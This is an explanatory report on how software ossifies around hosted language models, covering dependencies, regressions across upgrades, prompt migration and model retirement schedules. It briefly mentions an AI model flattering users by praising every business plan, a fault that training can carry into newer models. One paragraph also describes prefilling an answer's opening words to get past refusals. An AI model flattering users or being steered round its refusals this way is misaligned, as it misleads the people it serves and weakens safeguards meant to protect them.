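Model owners do not always know which systems use their model's output. Sculley and colleagues describe predictions that end up in files or logs, where engineers with a deadline use whatever signal is most convenient. Changing the model will then probably change those engineers' systems too. Tools for tracing dependencies on data are much less common than tools for tracing dependencies between pieces of code.

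A provider of a hosted model knows who its direct customers are because each request comes from an account. When OpenAI announces a model's retirement, it emails the customers who are actively using that model. Undeclared consumers are usually further downstream. For example, a support team might use a model to mark tickets as urgent, while the finance team, without telling anyone, uses the number of urgent tickets to plan staffing. If a new model marks 12% of tickets as urgent where the old one marked 8%, the staffing forecast rises by half even though customers have the same problems. The support team may well prefer the new labels and not know that it caused the increase.

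Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions, which might have forced the finance team to ask first. Such restrictions work inside one company but are much weaker for a language model's output, because anyone who receives text can copy it into another document or program.

### Hidden feedback loops

A model that learns from live data can affect its own future training. An online shop's model, for example, chooses which products people see and later learns from what they clicked. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop and think researchers can at least study it as a statistical problem. In a hidden feedback loop, two separate systems affect each other through the outside world. One might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them, so improving either one changes what people click and therefore what the other learns. The two systems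 can also belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's model can move share prices that another firm's model predicts.

A loop may form between a language model and the software its developer trains it with. In *Better Models*, Armin Ronacher (2026) investigated failures in Pi, a program that models use to edit code files. To make an edit, the model must supply the old and new text in a set format. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added made-up fields, such as "requireUnique" or "oldText2". The edits that Ronacher inspected were correct, but Pi rejected them because of the extra fields. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Older Claude models didn't have this problem.

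Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code, its own coding program, or something very similar. Claude Code silently discards fields it doesn't recognise and accepts several alternative names for the ones it does. A model that added a stray field in training would still complete the task and receive the reward, so training would do little to correct the habit. Developers of other programs would then have to make their software tolerate the same mistakes, which would make the habit harder to notice.

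This is plausible, but Ronacher presents it only as a hypothesis because Anthropic's training setup is private. The failures also depended heavily on context, and a simple request to edit a file never triggered them. They stopped in Ronacher's runs when a strict mode was turned on, which appears to prevent the model from writing fields outside the stated format. But strict mode would probably have stopped them whatever the cause. If Ronacher is right, the model is fitted to one program as closely as other programs are fitted to the model.

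### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer, spent years changing code that the rest of Google relied on. Wright observed that once an API has enough users, its written promises stop mattering: "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". A colleague, Titus Winters, named this Hyrum's law. In the SE Radio interview *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024), Wright traces the law to maintenance work across Google's code, where even the simplest change to a shared library could cause a failure in some distant system. Users come to rely on things such as speed without noticing, and the owner may end up having to preserve even the bugs.

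The law applies strongly to language models because they have a lot of visible behaviour that no contract covers. Their randomness offers some protection. The same request can produce different wording each time, so software that needs an exact sentence will fail while its programmer is still working on it. GREASE similarly exposes faulty servers by sending them varied values. But randomness doesn't stop people relying on a model's tendencies, such as how long its answers usually are or what it usually refuses.

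A product can come to depend on a model's tone. Anthropic describes its latest models as more direct and conversational than earlier ones, and less self-congratulatory in their progress reports. The change may be an improvement for most people but may still spoil a product whose writers had settled on the old tone. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user calls GPT-5.1 "a proven assistant behavior that newer models have not fully preserved".

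Changes in length and format are easier to measure. Claude Opus 5 gives longer answers by default than its predecessors, which could overflow a small box on a screen or hit an output limit set by the customer. Anthropic's latest models also default to writing mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting code that appears as backslashes and brackets on a page that cannot display it. Software can also depend on response time. Claude Fable 5 can work on a single hard request for many minutes, and Anthropic tells customers to adjust their time limits before switching to it.

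Customers also build around refusals. Some used to write the first few words of Claude's answer so that it would continue from there instead of refusing. The API for Claude 4.6 and most later models rejects requests that do this. Another old technique was to ask a model to set out its reasoning in the answer. On Claude Fable 5, asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning can trigger a refusal, because Anthropic uses safety classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Conversely, a company that relied on its model to refuse dangerous requests and had no filter of its own would be exposed if the next model refused less.

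Hyrum's law is weaker evidence of ossification than it may sound. It implies that any change to a popular model will probably break something for somebody, but it doesn't predict how many people will suffer or whether the owner will care. Providers in 2026 change tone, length and refusals with nearly every release.

### Code that reads the answer

A program that uses a model's answer needs code to extract the useful part. The answer often arrives as JSON, a common text format for structured data that allows more than one way to write the same thing. The "é" in "café", for example, can appear as itself or as a numeric code. A standard JSON parser treats the two as identical, but a program that searches the raw text for "café" will miss the coded version. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that the newer model may write such characters differently, so custom code that searches the raw text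 may need updating. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* tells customers moving from some older models to use a standard parser and to check for extra line breaks at the end of text.

Software can also break when the parts of a reply change position. Several recent Claude models think before they answer by default, so a reply may begin with a block of reasoning, and a program that takes the first block as the answer will then pick up the wrong text. Other changes remove information that software relies on. GPT-6 models no longer report the probability of each word when they are set to reason, so a program that used those probabilities to decide which answers a person should check can't do so any more.

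Sculley and colleagues use the term "glue code" for code that connects a general-purpose package to the rest of a system. They estimate that it may make up at least 95% of a mature machine learning system. Glue code "tends to freeze a system to the peculiarities of a specific package", they write, until testing an alternative becomes too expensive. They recommend putting a common interface around the package, which is roughly what shared request formats for language models now provide. However, a shared format doesn't remove every difference between models. Anthropic's models share an API, but the escaping of characters still changed between them.

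### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples, such as a company's past replies to complaints. It ties the customer more closely to a model than a prompt does. The customer can keep the examples, but the training produces a modified copy of one particular base model, and OpenAI runs that copy on its own servers.

OpenAI now retires fine-tuned versions of a model on the same date as the base model, but it used to give customers longer. According to a developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI shut down the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but let customers keep their fine-tuned versions of it until October 2026. Keeping an old model running for two more years only for customers who had customised it is an early sign of ossification. OpenAI still withdrew the fine-tuned versions, despite complaints from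 people who had spent a lot of time on them.

Customers who want to repeat their fine-tuning on a newer OpenAI model have few options left. In July 2026 OpenAI listed four models still open to fine-tuning: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the "mini" version of each. It will retire all four on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna in their place. But it will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform on January 6. Those customers will then have to get the behaviour they want through prompts or take their training examples elsewhere. One person in the thread planned to move to Mistral, a French AI company, or to an open model.

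### Stored embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. A company that wants to search its documents by meaning runs each one through an embedding model once and stores the results in an index. When someone types a question, the same model turns it into a list, and the program looks for the stored lists closest to it.

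Different embedding models represent the same text with different lists of numbers, so a new model's lists cannot be compared with the old ones. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and its successor text-embedding-3-small both produce 1,536 numbers for each text, so software can compare their lists without an error, but the results would be useless. On its page *text-embedding-ada-002*, Vercel tells customers not to mix them. A company that changes its embedding model therefore has to process every document again. In the forum thread *text-multilingual-embedding-002*, a Google Cloud customer asks whether newer models keep to the old numbers and is told to redo the whole database.

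The fee for this is low. A collection of 100 million documents with 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit by which providers measure text) contains 50 billion tokens. gentic.news gives prices equivalent to $0.02 per million tokens for text-embedding-3-small and $0.13 for the larger text-embedding-3-large, so the job would cost $1,000 or $6,500.

Most of the difficulty in moving to the larger model comes from the stored data and the rules built on it. The company must still have the original texts, because it cannot recover them reliably from the numbers. It also has to keep the old index running until the new one is ready. At four bytes per number, the old index in this example takes about 614 gigabytes, and the new one would need another 1.2 terabytes. Any rule based on similarity, such as "treat two texts as duplicates if they score above 0.85", needs a new threshold.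 *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing time for hundreds of millions of documents at days on specialised chips.

Researchers have tried to avoid rebuilding the search index by translating between models. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) trains a small adapter that converts the numbers the new model produces for a question into the old model's equivalent, so the old index can still be used. In Vejendla's tests, this recovered 95–99% of the search quality of a full rebuild with less than a hundredth of the computation.

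Zhao and colleagues object that an adapter should be compared with the old model instead. The company could have kept that model, so an adapter is only worth using if it does better. In one of their tests, a typical upgrade raised the share of relevant documents in the top ten results from 0.8335 to 0.8805, so an adapter would need 94.7% of the new model's quality just to equal the old one. The best of five kinds of adapter reached 64%. Across the pairs of models they tested, an adapter beat the old model only when the old and new models came from the same family, and then by too little to count as an improvement.

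Their preferred method uses the old index to suggest candidate documents, which the new model processes as they come up and then ranks. In the same test, this came within 0.0023 of the new model's quality after processing 26.4% of the collection. The method only postpones the rest of the work, because a company must process the whole collection before it can switch off the old index.

Zhao and colleagues, however, assume that the old model is still available. If the provider has retired it, the company can no longer use it to convert new questions into numbers that match those in its index, so it can't search the index. The method Zhao and colleagues prefer would also fail, because it uses the old model to read each question. A poor adapter might then be much better than nothing while the company rebuilds the index, and it could still be trained on the old numbers stored there.

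Providers have differed in how long they keep embedding models. OpenAI released text-embedding-ada-002 in December 2022 and still offers it in December 2026, at $0.10 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002*. No text embedding model was on the company's retirement list in November. By comparison, OpenAI will retire GPT-5 on December 11, after sixteen months. Google has retired embedding models sooner. In *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API*, it set end dates of August 14, 2025 for embedding-001 and January 14, 2026 for text-embedding-004, both less than two years after release. By February 2026, developers in the forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* were getting errors from both.

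In April 2026, OpenAI mistakenly included text-embedding-3-small in an email about forthcoming retirements. In the forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, one developer asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, because switching would mean redoing "the entire history". Others wrote that their products depended on it. OpenAI then sent a correction saying it was not retiring the model. OpenAI may have kept its embedding models available for so long because customers depend on them, or because they are cheap to run.

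### Models that grade or train other models

Companies often use one model to score another's answers, because having people read them all would be too slow or expensive. Replacing the grader then changes the scale on which answers are measured. Suppose an application scored 80 in January and 76 in June, after the company changed both the application and the grader. The company can't tell from these two scores whether the application improved, but it can if it kept the January answers and scores them again with the new grader. If they now score 72, the new grader is 8 points stricter and the application has improved by 4 points.

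A company could avoid this by keeping the grader on a fixed snapshot, much as Sculley and colleagues suggest freezing a copy of an unstable input. They note that a frozen copy goes stale and costs money to maintain. A snapshot of a hosted model also lasts only until the provider retires it. The grading software can disappear as well. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on November 30, 2026, and directed customers to another product, Promptfoo. Customers who kept their tests in those tools had to move them by that date, less than two weeks before GPT-5's retirement, when they would need the tests to check its replacement.

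When a company trains a small model on a larger one's answers, it creates a dependence that is harder to see. The small model can keep working after the larger one is retired, but it may have learned the larger model's faults. If the provider fixes those faults in the larger model, the small model still has them, and the provider may not know the small model exists.

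## What breaks when one model replaces another

A customer who has adapted prompts and code to a new model still has to check its answers, because it often gets things wrong that the old model got right, even when it is better overall. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from Qwen, a family of open-weight models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered "blue whale", which the paper's test counts as correct. Its successor, Qwen3, answered "howler monkey", although it scored about 4 points higher on average across the paper's tests.

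### Negative flips

The howler monkey is a negative flip, a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) as

NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[old model right on item *i* and new model wrong on item *i*]

N is the number of test items, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The rate is therefore the share of all items that the update broke. A positive flip is an item that the update fixed, and the change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips.

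If the old model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 750, the new model may have corrected 50 errors and introduced none, or corrected 130 and introduced 80. Accuracy rises by 5 points either way, but in the second case the negative flip rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of questions the old model got right, which would give 80 out of 700, or 11.4%. Anyone comparing rates from two papers has to check which total each one uses.

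Yan and colleagues judge the 8% flip rate against the rate expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The old model is right on 70% of questions and the new one is wrong on 25%, so unrelated mistakes would produce flips on 17.5% of questions. The actual rate is 46% of that.

Flips happen even when the new model is no more accurate. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of the disagreements go each way, swapping one copy for the other introduces new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one introduced new errors on about 3%. Providers of hosted models now release new versions every few months, and it is mostly their customers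 who have to deal with the flips. In 2020, companies may have updated trained models only sporadically because of this risk, as Yan and colleagues say.

### Three upgrades, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

A single flip may be chance, because a language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked each of three OpenAI models the same 900 questions 50 times. They took 500 questions on graduate-level knowledge from SuperGPQA, 100 on olympiad mathematics from Omni-MATH hard and 300 on following precise instructions from IFBench, all public benchmarks. The three models received identical requests except for the model name, as they would if a customer switched models by editing one line of code.

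For each question, Xu and Wu compared how many of its 50 answers each model got right. They used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely a difference at least that large would be if the two models were equally good at that question. With hundreds of questions, some will pass the test by luck, so they applied a correction meant to keep false alarms to 5% of the questions flagged. They also required a difference of at least 20 percentage points. A question would count as reliably regressed if the number of right answers fell from 45 to 25, but not if it fell from 45 to 40.

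| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
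| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both improvements and regressions. Xu and Wu summarize that upgrades with average gains of up to 7.3 points contained up to 8.3% reliably regressed items, but those two figures come from different benchmarks. The average rose by 7.3 points in mathematics, where 6.0% of items regressed, and by only 1.9 points in instructions, where 8.3% regressed.

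The regressions don't look like noise. When Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the answers between the two models 1,000 times for each row, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable change. The result also depends little on the 20-point threshold. The 8.3% would become 9.0% with a 10-point threshold and 7.3% with a 25-point one. But the test can miss smaller regressions, and 24.7% of the items in that row were too uncertain to classify.

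A customer who tries each case once with each model will learn much less. Across all nine rows, Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions. When they drew one answer at random from each model, only 87 of these showed up as a change from right to wrong. Another 88 changes from right to wrong were not reliable regressions, and eight of those were on questions where the new model was reliably better.

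The mathematics rows suggest a customer who skips a version may see less change overall. Going from GPT-5.4 to 5.5 reliably changed the results on 23% of the problems, and going from 5.5 to Sol changed 24%, but going directly from 5.4 to Sol changed only 15%, because some of the changes cancelled out.

These percentages do not describe ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with room for change. A question that every model always gets right can't show the effect of an upgrade. Of eleven candidate benchmarks, they kept only those where at least one model scored between 10% and 90% on at least 35% of the sampled questions. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge, just 2 of 30 questions met that condition. A company can expect fewer regressions on work that its model nearly always gets right.

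### Strict and loose scoring

IFBench scores each answer in two ways. The strict score uses the answer exactly as the model wrote it, while the loose score repeats the check after removing some superficial formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04.

So nearly all of the decline was in how exactly Sol followed the required format. A person reading the answers might not notice, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often, so the same upgrade can be harmless to one customer and a serious problem for another. Some regressions may also be easy to fix with a parser that tolerates differences in format.

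### An application with twenty behaviours

Suppose an application relies on 20 behaviours of a model, such as recognising a refund request or writing dates in a certain format, and each has an 8.3% chance of regressing in an upgrade. If they regress independently, the chance that none regresses is 0.917^20, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one does is about 82%.

The figure depends heavily on the behaviours regressing independently. A model that follows formats less reliably may break several behaviours at once. If the 20 behaviours regress in ten pairs, the chance of at least one regression is 58%. In five groups of four it is 35%, and if all 20 regress together it is only 8.3%. The average number of broken behaviours is about 1.7 in every case. Grouping therefore means that fewer applications break in a given upgrade, but those that do break lose more behaviours.

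The 8.3% is uncertain as well. It is probably too high for routine work, for the reason given above, and at 1% per behaviour, the chance that at least one of 20 independent behaviours regresses would be 18%. But Xu and Wu's percentages include questions that the old model usually got wrong, where there was little or no room for regression. Companies build on behaviours that already work, and the share of regressions among those would be higher. It seems reasonable to expect an upgrade to break something in an application with many separate uses of a model, but the exact probability is too uncertain to rely on.

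### Predicting which answers will fail

Testing would be easier if flips were confined to questions that were hard for the old model. Sheng and Lu checked this on five updates of small open-weight models, using the old model's confidence in its answer as a measure of difficulty. They scored how well low confidence predicted flips, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, but from 0.44 to 0.64 on the short programming problems in HumanEval, where low confidence was of little use.

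The new model's confidence worked better on multiple choice, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85, but only when Sheng and Lu limited the test to questions the old model had answered correctly. A company with live traffic doesn't know which questions those are, and without that information the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried several measures that compare the two models' probabilities or internal states, but none worked best for every task and update.

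Even an imperfect warning might help if the company can send risky requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests. Only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems. The old model repaired some flips but missed other questions that the new model had answered correctly. The method also requires keeping the old model in service and having access to the models' internals, which customers of a hosted model do not have. A company that relied on the method would have a new reason to object to the old model's retirement.

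### Whether old prompts still work

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) tested newer models at their company, Tursio, whose product turns plain-English questions into database queries. Each question triggers an average of 33 requests to a language model. The prompts they had written for GPT-4-32k passed all the company's tests on that model, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

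Many of the failures came from gaps in the old prompts. GPT-4.1 didn't put results in date order when a question mentioned "the last three months", because the prompt didn't include that instruction. Both new models misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a measure of time, though it had nothing to do with dates. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which the company's software couldn't interpret. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 had warned that the model followed instructions more closely and inferred less from them. That is an improvement for most purposes, but it broke prompts that relied on the model to infer missing instructions.

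Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. But they had adjusted both sets of prompts until the tests passed, so the two scores of 100% are weak evidence of how well the prompts work on other questions. They recognise this and built a second set of 110 questions from real customer use to prepare for later upgrades.

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison. It uses the term "model drifting" for the gap between a new model's score with a reused prompt and its score with the best prompt for that model, and calls this gap "common and severe". Its method for closing the gap first finds good prompts for both models on some practice tasks. A third model then describes how the two sets of prompts differ, and that description guides the rewriting of other prompts. The table shows the percentage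 of programming problems solved in a move from GPT-4o to o3, a stronger OpenAI model.

| Test | GPT-4o | o3 with GPT-4o's prompt | o3 with an adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.10 | 92.27 | 97.15 |
| MBPP | 79.80 | 77.92 | 80.44 |
| APPS | 12.00 | 32.67 | 36.44 |
| xCodeEval | 37.03 | 66.04 | 74.84 |
| CodeContests | 5.45 | 48.61 | 56.36 |

Adapting the prompt helped in every row. But a customer who has to leave GPT-4o will compare the first two columns, where o3 with the old prompt beat GPT-4o on four of the five tests. Keeping the old prompt mostly just made the improvement smaller. These scores are averages, so negative flips may not show up in them. Customers who move to a weaker model also fare worse. Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.70% of HumanEval with GPT-4o's prompt and 79.88% with an adapted one, still well below GPT-4o.

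Other studies give mixed results on how well prompts carry over. In earlier results collected in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), prompt rankings agreed only weakly across models, scoring 0.238 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. That score compares rankings, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a customer would lose by reusing a prompt. In the chess puzzles of *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a weaker model's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%, but whether a borrowed prompt helped depended on the pair of models.

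Prompts trimmed to suit one model may be the most likely to fail on another, because the new model may need words that the old one didn't. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers cut the worked examples in prompts to the minimum that a model needed, then tried the shortened prompts on five others. Most still worked, but one written for a Qwen model failed on all five when the models ran without randomness. Two of the longer ones reached at least 90% average accuracy on the other models.

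Some parts of a prompt also carry over between models better than others. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts for extracting details such as colour or screen size from Amazon product listings. The task description carried over reliably, but the output format rules and provider conventions needed adapting, which fits Xu and Wu's result on strict scoring. Venkataraman and colleagues automated the adaptation and report 97% less manual work. On text listings, the automated method raised three Amazon models' scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points over a standard prompt.

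Together, these results show that prompts make switching models moderately harder but don't prevent it. Most of a prompt still works on the new model, and the customer can find the broken parts by looking at negative flips, the examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) describes a method that revises a prompt using only these examples. The customer has to collect them while both models are still running.

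### Training a new model to agree with the old one

A developer can also try to prevent flips before release. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures its mistakes. In positive-congruent training, Yan and colleagues add a second term that measures how far the new model's output is from the old model's. Making one model imitate another's output in this way is called distillation. They give each training example a weight:

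- α + β if the old model got the example right
- α if the old model got it wrong

With α = 1 and β = 0, this is ordinary distillation, and the new model imitates the old one everywhere. With α = 0 and β above 0, it imitates the old model only where the old model was right. With both above 0, training favours the old model's correct answers but still pulls the new model towards the old one's mistakes.

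Yan and colleagues tested this on two training runs of the same image network. The negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving extra weight to the images that the old network got right, without imitating it, lowered the flip rate only to 5.72%. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered it to 1.70%, but took about 16 times as many parameters, which is impractical for large-scale use.

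In 2024, *MUSCLE*, by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, applied a similar idea to language models. It studied models that a developer had fine-tuned for one task by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. When the underlying model changes, the developer has to train a new adapter. MUSCLE then trains this new adapter further, pulling it towards the new model on each token it predicts correctly and towards the old model on each token it gets wrong.

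In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, MUSCLE cut the negative flip rate (the share of questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong) from 10.27% to 6.10% on a test of choosing sensible continuations. Accuracy also rose, from 72.91% to 79.53%, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer flips. Flips fell from 52% to 41% of the rate expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. By that measure, about 40% of the reduction came from greater agreement with the old model and the rest from fewer mistakes overall. MUSCLE helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such update flips rose slightly.

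*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method for image classifiers that have to learn new categories. During training, the method gives the new categories an artificial head start, so the network has to learn the old ones more firmly. The developer removes the head start before using the network. The network also learns from the old network and from a new one trained in the usual way. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, the method reduced the flip rate from 9.15% to about 6%.

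*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) takes a more limited approach. It keeps the existing model's answers and adds only the option to decline when a question has no answer. The developer sets the threshold for declining by checking how many previously correct answers would be lost.

### How agreement preserves faults

Customers may want the old model's answers even when they are wrong. The bank that added 0.10 to a faulty risk estimate would be better off if the fault stayed. Echterhoff and colleagues make a similar argument about people, who may have learned to work around a model's mistakes and would find new ones confusing. They therefore treat agreement on wrong answers as a benefit. For a developer trying to remove a fault, it is a danger. The methods differ in how far they guard against it:

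| Method | Where it favours agreement with the old model | Limited to what the old model got right? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | Everywhere | No |
| Positive-congruent training | Everywhere, but more where the old model was right | Only if α = 0 |
| MUSCLE | Where the model in training is wrong | No |
| Margin-preserving training | Correct predictions, by its authors' description | Yes |
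| Abstention | Answers that were correct before | Yes |

Echterhoff and colleagues also tried a version of MUSCLE that imitated the old model only where the old model was right. In a test of everyday physical reasoning, this version cut negative flips by 20%, compared with 34% for the usual version, and improved accuracy less. So a developer may have to give up some compatibility to avoid copying mistakes. The researchers name the transfer of old biases as a risk of their method but did not measure it.

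Training a new model to match the old one only on correct answers works only if the developer knows which answers are correct. Suppose the old model praises every business plan, and graders liked the praise and marked it correct. A new model that criticises a bad plan would then count as a negative flip. Even a method restricted to correct answers would train the new model not to criticise the plan, because the praise was marked correct.

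Distillation can pass on faults even when the grades are accurate, because the new model learns the probability the old model gave each possible answer, including the wrong ones. If the old model gave the right answer a probability of 60% and a harmful one 35%, a new model trained to match it would learn to give the harmful answer 35% too. It would pass a test that checks only the most likely answer. But if it chooses words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it would give the harmful answer about a third of the time.

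## How providers retire models and what happens to their customers

Customers can avoid negative flips by staying on the old model, but the provider of a hosted model decides how long it stays available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules for retiring models. They have kept withdrawing models even though this breaks many customers' applications. Their record is some of the best evidence of how far hosted models ossify.

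### Notice periods and earliest dates

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for image models and specialised variants, such as those for coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI advises against using them for critical work unless the customer can switch models quickly. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

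Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring any publicly released model. It also names the earliest date it might retire each active model, typically a year after release. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on October 15, 2026, and was still active in early December. Users of Claude 2 had 181 days' notice in 2025 and users of Claude Opus 3 had 189, but every notice since then has been between 60 and 114 days.

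Google also publishes earliest shutdown dates for its stable models. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed February 2026 as the earliest date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google shut the model down on June 1. According to a reply in the forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, previews get at least two weeks' notice. Google gave users of Gemini 3 Pro Preview only eleven days, from February 26 to March 9, 2026, but then redirected the old name to a newer preview so that requests still worked.

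Companies that resell access to models add their own rules. Databricks promises 30 or 90 days' notice in its *AI models maintenance policy*. If a model's maker gives only two weeks, Databricks tries to redirect requests to a similar version for the rest of the 30 days, provided that the replacement costs the same and accepts the same requests. Its retirement dates can differ from the maker's by months. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on June 15, 2026, while Databricks set the model's retirement for October 9. Databricks dropped Gemini 2.5 Flash on October 2, two months before Google did.

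Microsoft stops accepting new deployments of a model once it deprecates it, but existing deployments run until the model is retired. It set a retirement date of July 31, 2026 for four of its own specialised models, which analysed financial reports and trade regulations, and suggested no replacement. DigitalOcean normally gives 14 days' notice before retiring a model and removes the model from its control panel after seven days.

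News of a retirement may have to pass through several companies. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Some direct customers then have to warn their own customers. Make, which sells workflow automation, told its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that day.

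### Retirements from October 2026 to January 2027

The table lists the main retirements of these four months. The dates for Google's models from December onwards come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

| Date | Models | Days' notice | What happens to requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | Go to a newer model |
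| October 23 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini | 184 | Fail |
| November 30 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 | Fail |
| December 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | Go to a newer model |
| December 11 | GPT-5 (four sizes), o3, o3-pro | 183 | Fail |
| December 15 | Gemini 4 Argon | 14 | Go to a newer model |
| January 14 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | 92 | Fail |
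| January 22 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | Fail |

OpenAI's notice period for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is half of what its own rule requires for generally available models. In its list of retirements, OpenAI cites no safety or compliance concern that would explain the shorter notice. On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer started a thread about a shutdown "without required notice", and another asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a genuine behavioral replacement".

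Customers also complain about contradictory announcements. In *Deprecation notice*, a developer points out that OpenAI's email about the October 23 shutdown named the alias for GPT-4 Turbo but left out the snapshot it points to. The email also listed a preview model that OpenAI had already shut down in March.

The lifespans of the models in the table vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, and GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months, counting from the older of its two remaining snapshots. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced as its most capable model, will have lasted nine weeks.

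Only the smallest of the three main Gemini 2.5 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is still available, although in September the models looked as if they might be at an early stage of ossification. On September 18 Google promised to serve existing users "until further notice", and it gave that notice 45 days later. Since December 1, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged for them at the newer model's rates.

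Rerouting keeps most requests working, but it carries the same risk of unnoticed changes as any silent update. Some requests may still break because the newer models reject some settings that Gemini 2.5 accepted. Google also warns that Gemini 4 Carbon, the replacement for Argon, can spend longer thinking about hard tasks, which makes replies slower and more expensive.

### Why providers withdraw old models

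Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that retiring models is "currently necessary" for releasing new ones, because the cost and complexity of serving models publicly grow roughly in proportion to their number.

A provider's hardware needs depend on the number of models it serves as well as the number of requests, because a model can answer only while its weights are in the memory of specialised chips. If each model needs at least eight machines to hold its weights and cope with sudden demand, twenty little-used models take up 160 machines, even if ten could handle their combined traffic. Retiring all but one would free 152 machines.

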